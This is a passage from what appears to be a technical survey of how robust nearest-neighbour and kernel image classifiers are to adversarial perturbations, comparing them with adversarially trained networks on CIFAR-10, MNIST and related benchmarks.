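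With two values per input and δ = 0.1, there are 100 boxes, so 3,700 examples are enough. For CIFAR-10 and the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, δ must be 16/255, which gives 16 boxes along each of 3,072 dimensions. The theorem therefore requires about 10^3,700 examples. This is roughly the square root of the number of possible 32 by 32 colour images, which Torralba and colleagues put at about 10^7,400.

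However, fewer examples can be enough. The count includes every box, and almost all of them contain only patterns like television static that no camera would produce. The same proof works with 37 examples for each box in which images occur. If the images lie on a 28-dimensional surface, there are of the order of 16²⁸ such boxes, so about 2 × 10³⁵ examples are enough, ignoring constant factors. That is still far too many to collect for a classifier that compares pixels, but features from a trained network can be far less spread out. In *OCCAM* (2024), the distance to the nearest neighbour in such features fell quickly as the sample grew.

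### When accuracy is easy and robustness is hard

Theorem 2 gives an upper limit on the data 1-NN needs. Prach and Lampert's Theorem 1 shows that no other method can always succeed with much less. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of two-class problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a simple method learns to be 100% accurate, but every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

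Each input in the construction has many large features, which are +1 or −1 at random, and one small feature. A randomly generated table assigns a label to each combination of large features. The small feature is +δ when the label is positive and −δ when it is negative. A classifier can therefore be accurate using only the sign of the small feature. An attacker can set that feature to zero with a perturbation of size δ, and the classifier then needs the table to determine the label.

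With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. For the rest, the label is a coin flip, so robust accuracy can't exceed about 50.6%. Each additional large feature doubles the number of combinations, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially.

The theorem is about specially built problems, and nobody has shown that photographs are as extreme. But CIFAR-10 resembles them in one way, since much of what makes networks accurate lies in directions where images hardly vary. Prach and Lampert gave networks the first 16 principal directions together with all those after the 512th, leaving out the ones in between. An ordinary network labelled 86% of test images correctly. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which comes with certificates, reached a certified accuracy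 of only 35%, compared with 62% when it saw every direction. (The budget was 36/255 in ℓ2, or about 0.14.)

1-NN on pixels has much the same trade-off as the certified network. Small differences between images hardly affect its distances, so it resists small perturbations but can't make much use of small differences that reveal the class.

Prach and Lampert also measured how robustness depends on the amount of data by training certified networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. More computation without more data helped much less. Convolutional networks did about as well as networks without any built-in assumptions about images, although the two differ greatly in ordinary accuracy. With all the data, the certified network reached 93% on its training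 images but only 62% on test images, so the difficulty was generalising, as it is for 1-NN.

One proposed explanation for the steady gain from each doubling of the training set treats the networks as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Suppose the answer for a test image depends only on its few closest training examples. The chance that the n-th example added is among them is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of n, so each doubling helps about equally. This is meant as an intuition, not a proof.

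### More images

Experiments with k-NN itself show similarly slow gains. Whitelam (2018), in *Simple coarse graining and sampling strategies for image recognition*, classified MNIST digits by their most similar training image, measuring similarity by the angle between the two lists of pixel values. The error fell from 10% with 900 training images to about 2.8% with all 60,000, roughly as a power of the number of images. At that rate, halving the error takes about ten times as many images, and reaching 0.2% would take several hundred million.

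Torralba and colleagues tried this with 79 million natural images, which they collected from the web by searching for 75,062 English nouns and shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. They classified each new image by a vote among its 80 nearest neighbours, which also averaged out some of the many wrong labels. Recognition kept improving as the collection grew from 7,900 images to 79 million, but only with the logarithm of its size. Even at full size, only about a third of images had a neighbour whose pixels correlated with theirs above 0.8. Above that level, people became much more likely to judge that two images showed the same kind of thing.

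The method worked best where the collection was dense. People appear in 23% of the images, and the method found them about as well as a dedicated face detector of the time that worked on full-resolution photographs. It did worse as the classes became more specific.

### Better hand-designed distances

Changing the distance measure can improve accuracy far more than adding images, at least for digits. The choice of norm makes little difference. Lecture slides from Columbia University give an MNIST error of 2.83% for the ℓ3 norm and 3.09% for ℓ2. Tolerating small movements reduces the error much more, as these figures from Setterqvist and colleagues show.

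| Nearest-neighbour method on MNIST | Error |
|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance | 3.09% |
| ℓ2 distance, with copies of the training images shifted by one pixel | 2.3% |
| Distance that allows local deformations | 0.52% |
| Windowed distance, with shifted, rotated and stretched copies | 0.48% |

They devised the windowed distance, which centres a window of 11 by 11 pixels on each of the 784 pixels, finds the best match for that window among the training images of a class, and adds up the squared distances over all the windows. Different windows can match different training images, so in effect the method compares a new digit with a patchwork of old ones. On a slightly different split of MNIST, the windows alone reduced the errors on 10,000 test images from 266 to 106. Adding altered copies, for a total of 4.86 million training images, reduced them to 41.

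The classifiers that achieve these gains can still be certified. Shifted copies are additional stored examples, so the half-margin certificate from the second section still applies. For the windowed distance, each pixel belongs to at most 121 windows, so a perturbation of length r changes the distance to a class by at most 11r, and no perturbation shorter than 1/22 of the margin can change the label. This certificate isn't necessarily weaker, because windowed distances are up to 11 times as large as ordinary ones.

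MNIST digits suit nearest-neighbour methods unusually well because each image contains a single object, centred and scaled to a standard size, on an empty background. Setterqvist and colleagues name this as probably the main restriction of their study. For photographs, Torralba and colleagues tried a distance measure that can mirror, move and rescale the stored image, then shift each pixel within a 5-by-5 window. It found better neighbours than plain pixel distance, but recognition still improved only slowly with more data. Small shifts can line up two cats in the same pose, but they can't turn a cat seen from the front into one seen from the side or replace the grass behind it with snow.

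## How do they compare with adversarially trained networks, and what does low accuracy cost?

Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A classifier that labels 40% of images correctly and never changes its answer under attack has a robust accuracy of 40%, while a network that labels 93% correctly and misclassifies a quarter of those under attack still has about 70%. On CIFAR-10, 1-NN on raw pixels doesn't reach 40% even before an attack, so adversarially trained networks easily beat it at the perturbation budget used in their training. The results that favour 1-NN come from simpler tasks or from attacks that weren't used to train the networks, and some of these results are weaker evidence than they appear.

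### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under attack at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. In April 2026 it listed 98 defences and one undefended network. The table shows five of the 99.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Most robust entry without extra or synthetic training images | 86.10% | 58.09% |
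| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Entry with certificates | 44.73% | 32.64% |
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |

The top-ranked network was trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the real ones. The network cited in the first section at 75.28% was second on that list, because a modified attack had reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

Of the 98 defences, 89 are more accurate under attack than 1-NN is without an attack (35.46%, measured by Park and colleagues). Keeping only the first 30 principal directions raises k-NN's accuracy to 41.78%, but 82 of the defences still exceed that under attack. Most of the defences' figures are only upper limits on their robust accuracy, but the entry with certificates has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. To match it, 1-NN would have to keep 91% of its correct answers under attack.

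Networks also do worse on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best entry on RobustBench is 75.22% accurate on clean images and 42.66% under attack.

### Forty-five two-class problems

Hagai and Weiss gave 1-NN an easier task, which was to tell apart the images of just two CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and frogs. The ten classes form 45 such pairs. For each pair, they compared 1-NN with ResNet18, a common convolutional network, which they trained in five ways:

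- ordinary training
- ordinary training that stopped early, after 20 passes through the data
- TRADES with its recommended settings
- TRADES with the settings that gave the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy for that pair
- TRADES against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations together

They calculated the robust accuracy of 1-NN exactly. They attacked the networks with a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically, so the networks' figures are upper limits on their robust accuracy. The table gives averages over the 45 pairs, measured on test images. The last row, added for comparison, shows a classifier that always gives the same answer.

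| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.11% | 58.76% | 52.96% |
| Ordinary training | 86.02% | 32.49% | 13.49% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 74.29% | 53.18% | 36.02% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.24% | 58.51% | 14.07% |
| TRADES, tuned | 92.71% | 73.36% | 27.87% |
| TRADES, both norms | 94.36% | 72.58% | 28.62% |
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 50% |

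With its recommended settings, TRADES was no better than 1-NN, even under the kind of attack it was trained against. Tuning added 15 percentage points, but Hagai and Weiss tried 600 settings for each pair. One TRADES training run took about 7,500 seconds, whereas indexing the training images for 1-NN took a third of a second. At 7,500 seconds each, 600 full runs would take 52 days on one graphics processor.

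Under the ℓ∞ attack, 1-NN kept 78% of its clean accuracy and tuned TRADES kept 79%. 1-NN therefore loses mainly because it starts lower. If it had started at 92.71% and kept the same share, its robust accuracy would have been 72.5%, less than a point behind TRADES. (This is probably generous to 1-NN. The images it now gets wrong would tend to lie close to the boundary even if a better distance put them on the right side.)

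Under the ℓ2 attack, 1-NN kept 71% of its clean accuracy, while tuned TRADES kept 30%. Hagai and Weiss base their argument that 1-NN is robust mostly on this difference.

### How much more robust is 1-NN?

A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on every balanced two-class problem, whatever the attack. Under the ℓ2 attack, this constant classifier beats all five networks, and 1-NN beats it by only 3 points. The accuracy of 1-NN has a standard deviation of 9 points across pairs, so it probably does worse than the constant classifier on many of them. The networks are therefore fragile at this ℓ2 budget, but there is little evidence that 1-NN is useful there. Under the ℓ∞ attack, 1-NN does somewhat better, scoring 9 points above the constant classifier, compared with 23 for tuned TRADES.

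Hagai and Weiss also average the two robust accuracies and describe the average as robustness to both kinds of perturbation. It is 55.84% for 1-NN and 50.60% for tuned TRADES. But every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget, so the accuracy against an attacker who may use either is the ℓ2 figure. By that figure, 1-NN leads TRADES by 25 points instead of 5, but its lead over a classifier that always gives the same answer is smaller.

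An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 lets an attacker change each of the 100 values that most affect the network's output by 44/255, more than five times the largest change used in TRADES training. This makes it hard to accept their claim that the ℓ2 perturbations are only slightly different from those used in that training.

1-NN lost only 6 more points under the larger budget because two photographs usually differ almost everywhere, so an attacker gains little by concentrating the change on a few values. By the formulas in the second section, an attacker who moves an image from one stored example towards another gains in proportion to √N × ε‖v‖₂ with the ℓ2 budget and ε‖v‖₁ with the ℓ∞ budget, where v is the difference between the two examples and N is the number of values. These gains are equal if v is spread evenly over all the values. If the entries of v follow a bell curve, the ℓ∞ attacker still achieves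 about 80% of what the ℓ2 attacker does. Concentrating the change can help more against a network, whose answer can depend much more on some values than on others.

The version of TRADES trained on both norms reached only 28.62% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack. TRADES balances clean accuracy against robustness, which discourages giving the same answer for every input. Still, a network trained without regard to clean accuracy could reach at least 50% at this budget, which suggests that these networks are not the strongest possible comparison under ℓ2 attacks.

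The perfect scores of 1-NN on the training images, reported in the second section, are even weaker evidence, because 1-NN would resist small changes to those images even if their labels were random. When Yang and colleagues assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random, half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels was still twice the usual perturbation budget. 1-NN with ℓ∞ distance would therefore have a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images, although it couldn't do better than guessing on new ones.

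How much the low clean accuracy costs in use depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that a share q of the inputs carry the worst ℓ2 perturbation within 1.74 and the rest are clean. The overall accuracy, in per cent, is then

75.11 − 22.15q for 1-NN, and 92.71 − 64.84q for tuned TRADES.

1-NN and TRADES perform equally well when attackers alter a fraction q = 0.41 of inputs, and 1-NN is better only above that. If the attackers keep to the ℓ∞ budget, TRADES is better for every q.

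### The digit results

Hagai and Weiss ran the same comparison on 45 pairs of MNIST digits and 45 pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, with 100 test images for each pair. They allowed perturbations of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 8.4 (√784 × 0.3) in ℓ2. For 1-NN on MNIST, they report a clean accuracy of 99.56% and robust accuracies of 79.40% in ℓ∞ and 85.42% in ℓ2.

The two robust accuracies can't both be right if they are for the same images. The ℓ2 attacker can make every change that the ℓ∞ attacker can, so the ℓ2 figure can't be higher.

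The ℓ2 figure is also far too high. An attacker can always replace an image with the nearest stored image of the other class, so no robustness radius can exceed the distance to that image. In practice the radius is much smaller, because the decision boundary lies between the two images. For the digits 3 and 5, the exact search in the fourth section found an average radius of 2.475 with 2,000 training images. If even 30% of the images had a radius of 8.4, the average would be above 2.5. That search covers only one of the 45 pairs and used less training data, but the other pairs would have to be very different to produce an average of 85%. Sitawarin and Wagner reported that an average perturbation of 3.07 fooled their MNIST defence, which applies k-NN to a network's internal features. They presented that defence as well ahead of earlier ones.

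A budget of 8.4 makes little sense for MNIST digits. An MNIST image, treated as a vector of pixel values, has a typical Euclidean length of about 9. An attacker with this budget can remove more than nine tenths of such a digit's brightness, and can turn any digit with a length below 8.4 black. Hagai and Weiss checked by eye that the budgets preserve the correct label on CIFAR-10, but they report no such check for the digits. The large budget seems to have lowered the accuracy of the version of TRADES trained on both norms, which had an ℓ∞ robust accuracy of 5.75% on MNIST, compared with 97.09% for tuned TRADES.

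The MNIST ℓ2 figures therefore shouldn't count as evidence for 1-NN, and the Fashion-MNIST figures at the same budget are no more reliable. The CIFAR-10 figures don't have these problems. Their ℓ2 accuracy is lower than their ℓ∞ accuracy, as it must be, and a budget of 1.74 is small compared with typical distances between photographs.

### Attacks that a network did not train against

Researchers already knew that adversarial training in one norm can leave a network weak in another. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the most successful defence. The network was 88.79% accurate against the best ℓ∞ attack of the time at a budget of 0.3, but ℓ2 perturbations as small as those that fool undefended networks also fooled it. Its ℓ∞ result is also less impressive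 than it seems. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before it enters an ordinary network works nearly as well.

Schott and colleagues concluded that the network overfits to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that it did exactly what it was trained to do. Their example of concentric spheres in the third section shows that the best boundary for one norm is generally not the best for another, so some weakness in ℓ2 is to be expected.

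They point out that the alternative Schott and colleagues proposed has the same problem. It is related to the distance-to-class classifier from the second section. It uses a separate generative network for each digit, trained to generate images of that digit. To classify a new image, it searches for the closest image each network can generate, with a penalty for unusual ones, and picks the digit with the best match. Its accuracy was 80% under ℓ2 attacks but 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. A version that rounded the pixel values first reached 77% under ℓ∞ attacks and 39% under ℓ2.

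Hagai and Weiss tested the same weakness on a larger scale. They used an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 to attack all 69 CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench then offered for the ℓ∞ budget, some of them trained with millions of extra images. 1-NN was more robust than almost all of them. Since 1-NN is only about 35% accurate on all ten classes even without an attack, nearly every network must have fallen below that. One network was less than 5% accurate under the ℓ2 attack, even on its own training images. Under the ℓ∞ attack on test images, the networks were still more robust than 1-NN.

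They argue from this that 1-NN should serve as a baseline for adversarial training. Real systems may face many kinds of perturbation, so testing a network only on the kind it trained against overstates its robustness. 1-NN has no training procedure that could favour one norm, and it takes almost no work to set up. If an elaborate defence does worse than 1-NN on an unfamiliar attack, its robustness is narrow. This is a reasonable use of 1-NN, provided that a classifier that always gives the same answer is included as a second baseline.

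Hagai and Weiss don't recommend 1-NN on pixels for classifying images, because its accuracy with a finite training set is far below the best available. They expect more from nearest neighbours in other feature spaces.

### Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's test on MNIST

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared nearest neighbours with two MNIST networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially by the method of Mądry and colleagues. They generated perturbed images with an iterative ℓ∞ attack on each network, then gave the same images to the nearest-neighbour classifier. On images generated against the adversarially trained network, nearest neighbours were about as accurate as the network up to a perturbation budget of 0.3, the size used in its training. At 0.5, the network's accuracy was 0% and that of nearest neighbours was 78%.

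The attack targeted the network, so the 78% shows only that perturbations designed for the network often fail to transfer to nearest neighbours. It is not a robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact robust accuracy of 1-NN on MNIST as 72.94% at a budget of 0.1, so at 0.5 it can't be higher than that and is probably much lower.

When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked nearest neighbours directly, the result was the opposite. Their attack repeatedly finds the nearest stored examples, then moves the image away from those of the correct class and towards the others. The resulting images fooled nearest neighbours but not the adversarially trained network. The two classifiers make different mistakes, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suggest combining them.

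The images that fooled nearest neighbours had begun to look like different digits. One started as a 0, and most people would read the altered version as an 8, but the network still labelled it 0 with a confidence of 0.91. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that the network is wrong here, since its answer should change when the digit does. If so, part of the difference in measured robustness arises because the perturbation budget is large enough to change the correct label. However, they observed this in only a few examples and didn't measure how often it happens.

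On MNIST, the adversarially trained network is clearly more robust than 1-NN at budgets up to 0.3. Its robust accuracy is 88.79% at a budget of 0.3, well above the 72.94% of 1-NN at only 0.1. The 88.79% is an upper limit, but it came from the best attack researchers had found by then.

1-NN compares better with networks that were not adversarially trained, though its lead is not always large. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, Wang and colleagues found an exact robust accuracy of 21.75% for 1-NN and at most 18.15% for a network. On clean images, 1-NN was 76.53% accurate and the network 90.64%. 1-NN therefore kept only 28% of its clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 76% on MNIST at the same budget. Choosing 1-NN over the network for Fashion-MNIST would mean losing 14 points of clean accuracy for a small gain under attack, and both would misclassify most attacked images.

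### Kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested smoother relatives of the nearest-neighbour rule. In a kernel machine, as in the kernel classifiers of the third section, every training example votes. The score of each class for an input x is

α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where training sets the weights α and the kernel K measures similarity. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), and the length scale σ determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. If two stored images are 9.0 and 9.2 away from the input, the closer one counts about 1,450 times as much as the other when σ = 0.5, but only 1.12 times as much when σ = 4.

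Kernel ridge regression, a common type of kernel machine, fits the scores to the training labels by least squares. It becomes 1-NN in the limit as σ approaches zero. When σ is extremely small, each training example resembles only itself, so its weight is its own label multiplied by a constant, and the nearest example outweighs all the others combined. Unlike 1-NN, a kernel machine with a moderate σ has useful gradients, so ordinary attacks work on it.

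Yadav and colleagues tuned each model for clean accuracy, then attacked it with both projected gradient descent and the self-adjusting version that Hagai and Weiss used, and kept the lower result. They tested on three sets of small grey-scale images: Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST). Kernel machines were consistently more robust than networks with ordinary training. The advantage reached about 40 points with all ten classes and 70 points on one two-class problem. A shorter length scale, which brings the method closer to 1-NN, made kernel machines more robust, and a smoother kernel made them less robust.

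Some kernel machines were more robust than adversarially trained networks. The most robust type was kernel logistic regression, which fits its weights with the loss function that most networks use. The table shows accuracy under attack on KMNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression | 73.4% |
| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
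| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 16.2% |
| Kernel ridge regression | 12.5% |

The networks had trained against perturbations of only 16/255, so this attack is two and a half times as large as any used in their training. As in the experiments of Hagai and Weiss, the distance-based method looks best outside the networks' training conditions. Kernel logistic regression also shares 1-NN's weakness of low accuracy, and did worse on clean images than almost all the other models. But Yadav and colleagues also compared the smallest perturbations that fooled each model on individual images, a measure that depends less on clean accuracy. For the typical KMNIST image, the perturbation had to be nearly twice as large to fool kernel logistic regression as to fool the adversarially trained networks.

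Using distances isn't enough to produce such robustness, since kernel ridge regression also uses them and scores low. All three kernel machines in the table use the same Gaussian kernel and formula, and differ only in how training sets the weights and the length scale.

All these results come from attacks, and nobody has certified them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks, which were developed for neural networks, might overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. To check for misleading gradients, they added an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. It found no general problem, but it showed that one variant, a fast approximation of the Laplacian kernel (a less smooth alternative to the Gaussian), was much less robust than it had seemed.

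On photographs, most of the advantage disappears. Kernel machines did better than fully connected networks on four of five randomly chosen pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, but by at most 4 points. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and better under ℓ∞ attacks. Yadav and colleagues limit their recommendation to simpler datasets, where kernel machines can compete on clean accuracy and are quick to train. Kernel logistic regression took about 30 seconds to train on Fashion-MNIST, while adversarially trained networks took 12 to 15 minutes. Adversarial training made kernel machines even more robust but took about 24 hours.

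They also tested kernel machines that learn their own distance measure. After each round of training, the machines give more weight to the directions in which their predictions change fastest. On the SVHN house numbers, this reweighting added 20 points to the accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine and made it the most robust model in the comparison. In other tests, more rounds of learning made the classifier less robust, even where clean accuracy improved.

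## Can learned features raise accuracy without losing robustness?

Learned features make nearest-neighbour classifiers far more accurate, but on photographs the classifiers have so far lost most of their robustness as a result. An encoder is a learned function, usually a neural network, that turns an input into a vector of features, and k-NN can compare these vectors instead of pixels. Using k = 75 and the features of an ordinary network, Sitawarin and Wagner classified 93.01% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, whereas k-NN on pixels gets about a third right. But perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5 reduced the accuracy of their classifier to 0.12%.

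On ImageNet, k-NN reached 78.3% accuracy with features from DINO, a network that Caron and colleagues trained without labels in 2021. DINO's training didn't include attacked images, so this accuracy is not evidence of robustness.

### The certificate for features

Suppose the encoder has Lipschitz constant L, and let m be the neighbour margin between feature vectors instead of images. A perturbation of length r moves the feature vector by at most Lr. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any stored vector then changes by at most Lr. The 1-NN label is safe if Lr is below half the margin, which means

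r < m / (2L).

Sitawarin and Wagner prove the case L = 1. With a feature margin m of 0.4, the certificate is 0.2 when L = 1 but only 0.004 when L = 50, which is about the size of a change of one step out of 255 in a single colour value. Multiplying every feature by 10 doesn't enlarge the certificate, because m and L both grow tenfold.

In principle, an encoder can improve accuracy and robustness together. In the fifth section's example, a cat on grass was 14.4 from the same cat on snow and 8.3 from a dog on grass. An encoder that discards the background pixels has Lipschitz constant L = 1, because dropping pixels never increases the distance between two images. The two cats are now at distance 0 and the dog is still 8.3 away, so 1-NN classifies the cat correctly with a certificate of about 4.2. In real photographs the background isn't always in the same place, so the encoder has to find the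 cat first. That takes a much more complicated function, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to keep small.

A second obstacle is that the features useful for classification can account for little of the distance between images. Prach and Lampert's network reached 85% on CIFAR-10 using only directions that contain 2% of the variance. In those directions, two images are typically only about 14% (√0.02) as far apart as they are overall. An encoder with L = 1 that relies on those directions can't increase that distance, so its margins are small. A larger L can increase it, but the certificate divides by L, which cancels the gain.

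Sitawarin and Wagner measured how much several MNIST encoders magnify tiny changes to real images. The average factor was 26.24 for an ordinary network, 1.76 for one with ℓ2 adversarial training, and 1.47 for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. These averages can't replace L in the certificate, because L is at least as large as the largest factor at any input.

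### Learned linear distances

The simplest encoder multiplies the input by a matrix G. The ℓ2 distance between two outputs is then a Mahalanobis distance, which weights some directions more heavily than others. The walls between Voronoi cells stay flat, so the exact methods of the fourth section still work. Wang and colleagues (2020) give the distance from an input to the wall between a correct example x0 and a wrong one x1:

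r = (D1² − D0²) / (2‖M(x1 − x0)‖),

where D0 and D1 are the learned distances from the input to x0 and x1, and M is GᵀG. If G leaves inputs unchanged, this is the wall formula from the second section.

Suppose a red example lies at (0, 0) and a blue one at (0.1, 2). With ordinary distance, an input at (0, 0) is about 1.0 from the decision boundary. Now suppose the first measurement separates the classes reliably, and a learned distance multiplies it by 50. The boundary moves to within 0.058 of the input, because a tiny change in the first measurement now outweighs the difference in the second. Giving more weight to a small but informative difference can make a classifier more accurate, but it also lets an attacker change the label with a much smaller perturbation.

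Wang and colleagues computed exact robust accuracies for 1-NN with several learned distances, under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Neighbourhood components analysis (NCA) makes it likely that an example's near neighbours share its label. Large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN) pulls neighbours of the same class together and keeps examples of other classes beyond a margin. ARML is Wang and colleagues' own method.

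| Distance | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ℓ2 | 96.7% | 72.6% | 85.5% | 39.4% |
| NCA | 97.5% | 54.8% | 88.4% | 16.6% |
| LMNN | 96.8% | 0.1% | 85.8% | 0.9% |
| ARML | 97.6% | 77.8% | 87.3% | 43.2% |

LMNN fails under attack even though it trains for a large margin. It measures that margin in the learned distance, so the margin can grow just because G stretches the space.

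ARML instead enlarges r, the distance that an attacker has to cover in the original space. For each training example, it randomly picks one nearby example of the same class and one of another class, computes r from the formula, and adjusts G to increase it. The training example itself doesn't count as a neighbour, since otherwise every distance function would classify the training set perfectly. With k = 11, ARML raised certified accuracy on MNIST at the same budget from 64.0% to 72.4%.

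ARML was more robust than ordinary distance on all six datasets in the 1-NN tests, until the perturbations were so large that both failed on almost every input. The largest gain was on Splice, a collection of DNA sequences, where clean accuracy rose from 68.0% to 87.0% and robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.1 rose from 48.7% to 76.7%, though ordinary distance was already a poor choice for that dataset. None of the six datasets contains everyday photographs like those in CIFAR-10, and a linear map can't undo a change of viewpoint.

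*Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) has a similar aim. Its method enlarges the region in which a training example can move without changing the label of its nearest neighbour, and can be combined with existing methods that learn from triplets of examples. In experiments it was more accurate than earlier robust methods on clean and noisy data, but noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

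Training can also increase a nearest-prototype classifier's certified distances by moving its stored points. Voráček and Hein did this on MNIST and obtained stronger ℓ2 guarantees than neural networks had at the time.

For CIFAR-10 they used LPIPS, a distance between the internal features of a trained network, and measured the attacker's budget in LPIPS too. The certificate then no longer includes L, because the half-margin rule applies to LPIPS directly. But the guarantee covers only perturbations that are small in LPIPS, and a change that is small in pixels may be large in LPIPS.

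*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* uses a separate matrix for each input to measure distance. This makes certification harder, because a perturbation both moves the input and changes how distances from it are measured. The constant κ, which plays the role of L, must account for both effects. With the settings in the paper's experiments, κ is at least about 1,200 for any data, so a margin of 1 in the learned distance certifies robustness only to perturbations shorter than about 0.0004. Real distances may change far more slowly than this worst case.

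The experiments tested random noise on 13 datasets. The adaptive distance had an average accuracy of 87.7% on clean data, compared with 87.4% for ordinary distance, but it lost more under the stronger noise (5.8 points compared with 3.8). The paper attributes the larger loss mainly to the sharpness of the learned distances, which usually led the tuning procedure to choose k = 1.

### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

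A network can also have a known Lipschitz constant if its design and training enforce one. Sitawarin and Wagner trained an autoencoder on MNIST whose encoder had a Lipschitz constant of 1, and added a loss term that pushed different classes apart in the most compressed layer. They then ran 1-NN on each layer and certified the predictions with the half-margin rule.

| Input to 1-NN | Clean accuracy | Average certificate | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
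|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.83% | 0.957 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.01% | 0.858 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.23% | 0.782 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 0.430 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Most compressed layer | 97.52% | 0.391 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.7 points from the pixels to the most compressed layer, while the average certificate fell by more than half. A function with L = 1 can shrink distances but not stretch them, and each layer shrinks the margins a little more.

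True robustness may have fallen less than the table suggests. A layer that shrinks the margins may also shrink the attacker's perturbations, but the certificate does not account for this. On the first layer, an attack found perturbations with an average length of 1.82, more than twice the average certificate.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, tried to get robustness from an ordinary network by looking up neighbours at several layers. Their reasoning was that an attacked image starts out close to its own class and ends up, at the last layer, close to the wrong one. Somewhere in between, the labels of its neighbours have to change, and a vote over all layers might expose this. The method works as follows:

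1. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose outputs are most similar to those of the new image.
2. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
3. Make the same count for several hundred held-out images, using their correct labels. Find the share of them with a count at least as high as the new image's.
4. Predict the label with the highest share. This share is the prediction's credibility.

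A network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. Suppose 290 of them are sixes, so the count against "six" is 10. If 600 of 750 held-out images have a count of 10 or more, the credibility is 0.8. Suppose an attacked six has 150 fives, 110 sixes and 40 other digits among its neighbours. The method predicts "five" with a count of 150 against it, and if only 15 held-out images have a count at least that high, the credibility is 0.02.

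Papernot and McDaniel tested this on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images in 43 classes. The iterative attack in the table changes the image in repeated steps, within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.25 for MNIST, 0.05 for SVHN and 0.1 for GTSRB. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes the network misclassify an image. Each cell gives the accuracy of the network alone, then that of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors.

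| Dataset | Clean | Iterative attack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% / 99.1% | 0.7% / 16.8% | 0.7% / 94.4% |
| SVHN | 90.6% / 90.9% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 4.7% / 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% / 93.6% | 6.5% / 13.6% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

Using the neighbours barely reduced accuracy on clean images, and it restored the correct label for most images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. But both attacks targeted the network and did not account for the neighbours. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the network's prediction changes, when most neighbours at the earlier layers still have the correct label.

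Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack. For each input, they found the image from another class with the most similar first-layer output, then altered the input to bring its first-layer output closer to that image's. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. They still considered the method robust to this attack, because the altered images they inspected had become ambiguous or had begun to look like the other class.

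### An attack on the whole vote

Imitating one guide image at the first layer is much harder than the attacker's real task, which is only to win the vote. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked the vote directly. They took a group of training images from a wrong class and minimised

Σ σ(‖fλ(xi) − fλ(x + δ)‖ − ηλ),

where the sum runs over the guide images xi and all the layers λ. Here fλ is the output of layer λ, and ηλ is the typical distance to the 75th neighbour at that layer. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a guide adds little to the sum once it is close enough to get a vote. The attacker therefore gains nothing by bringing it closer still, and can concentrate on guides that don't yet count.

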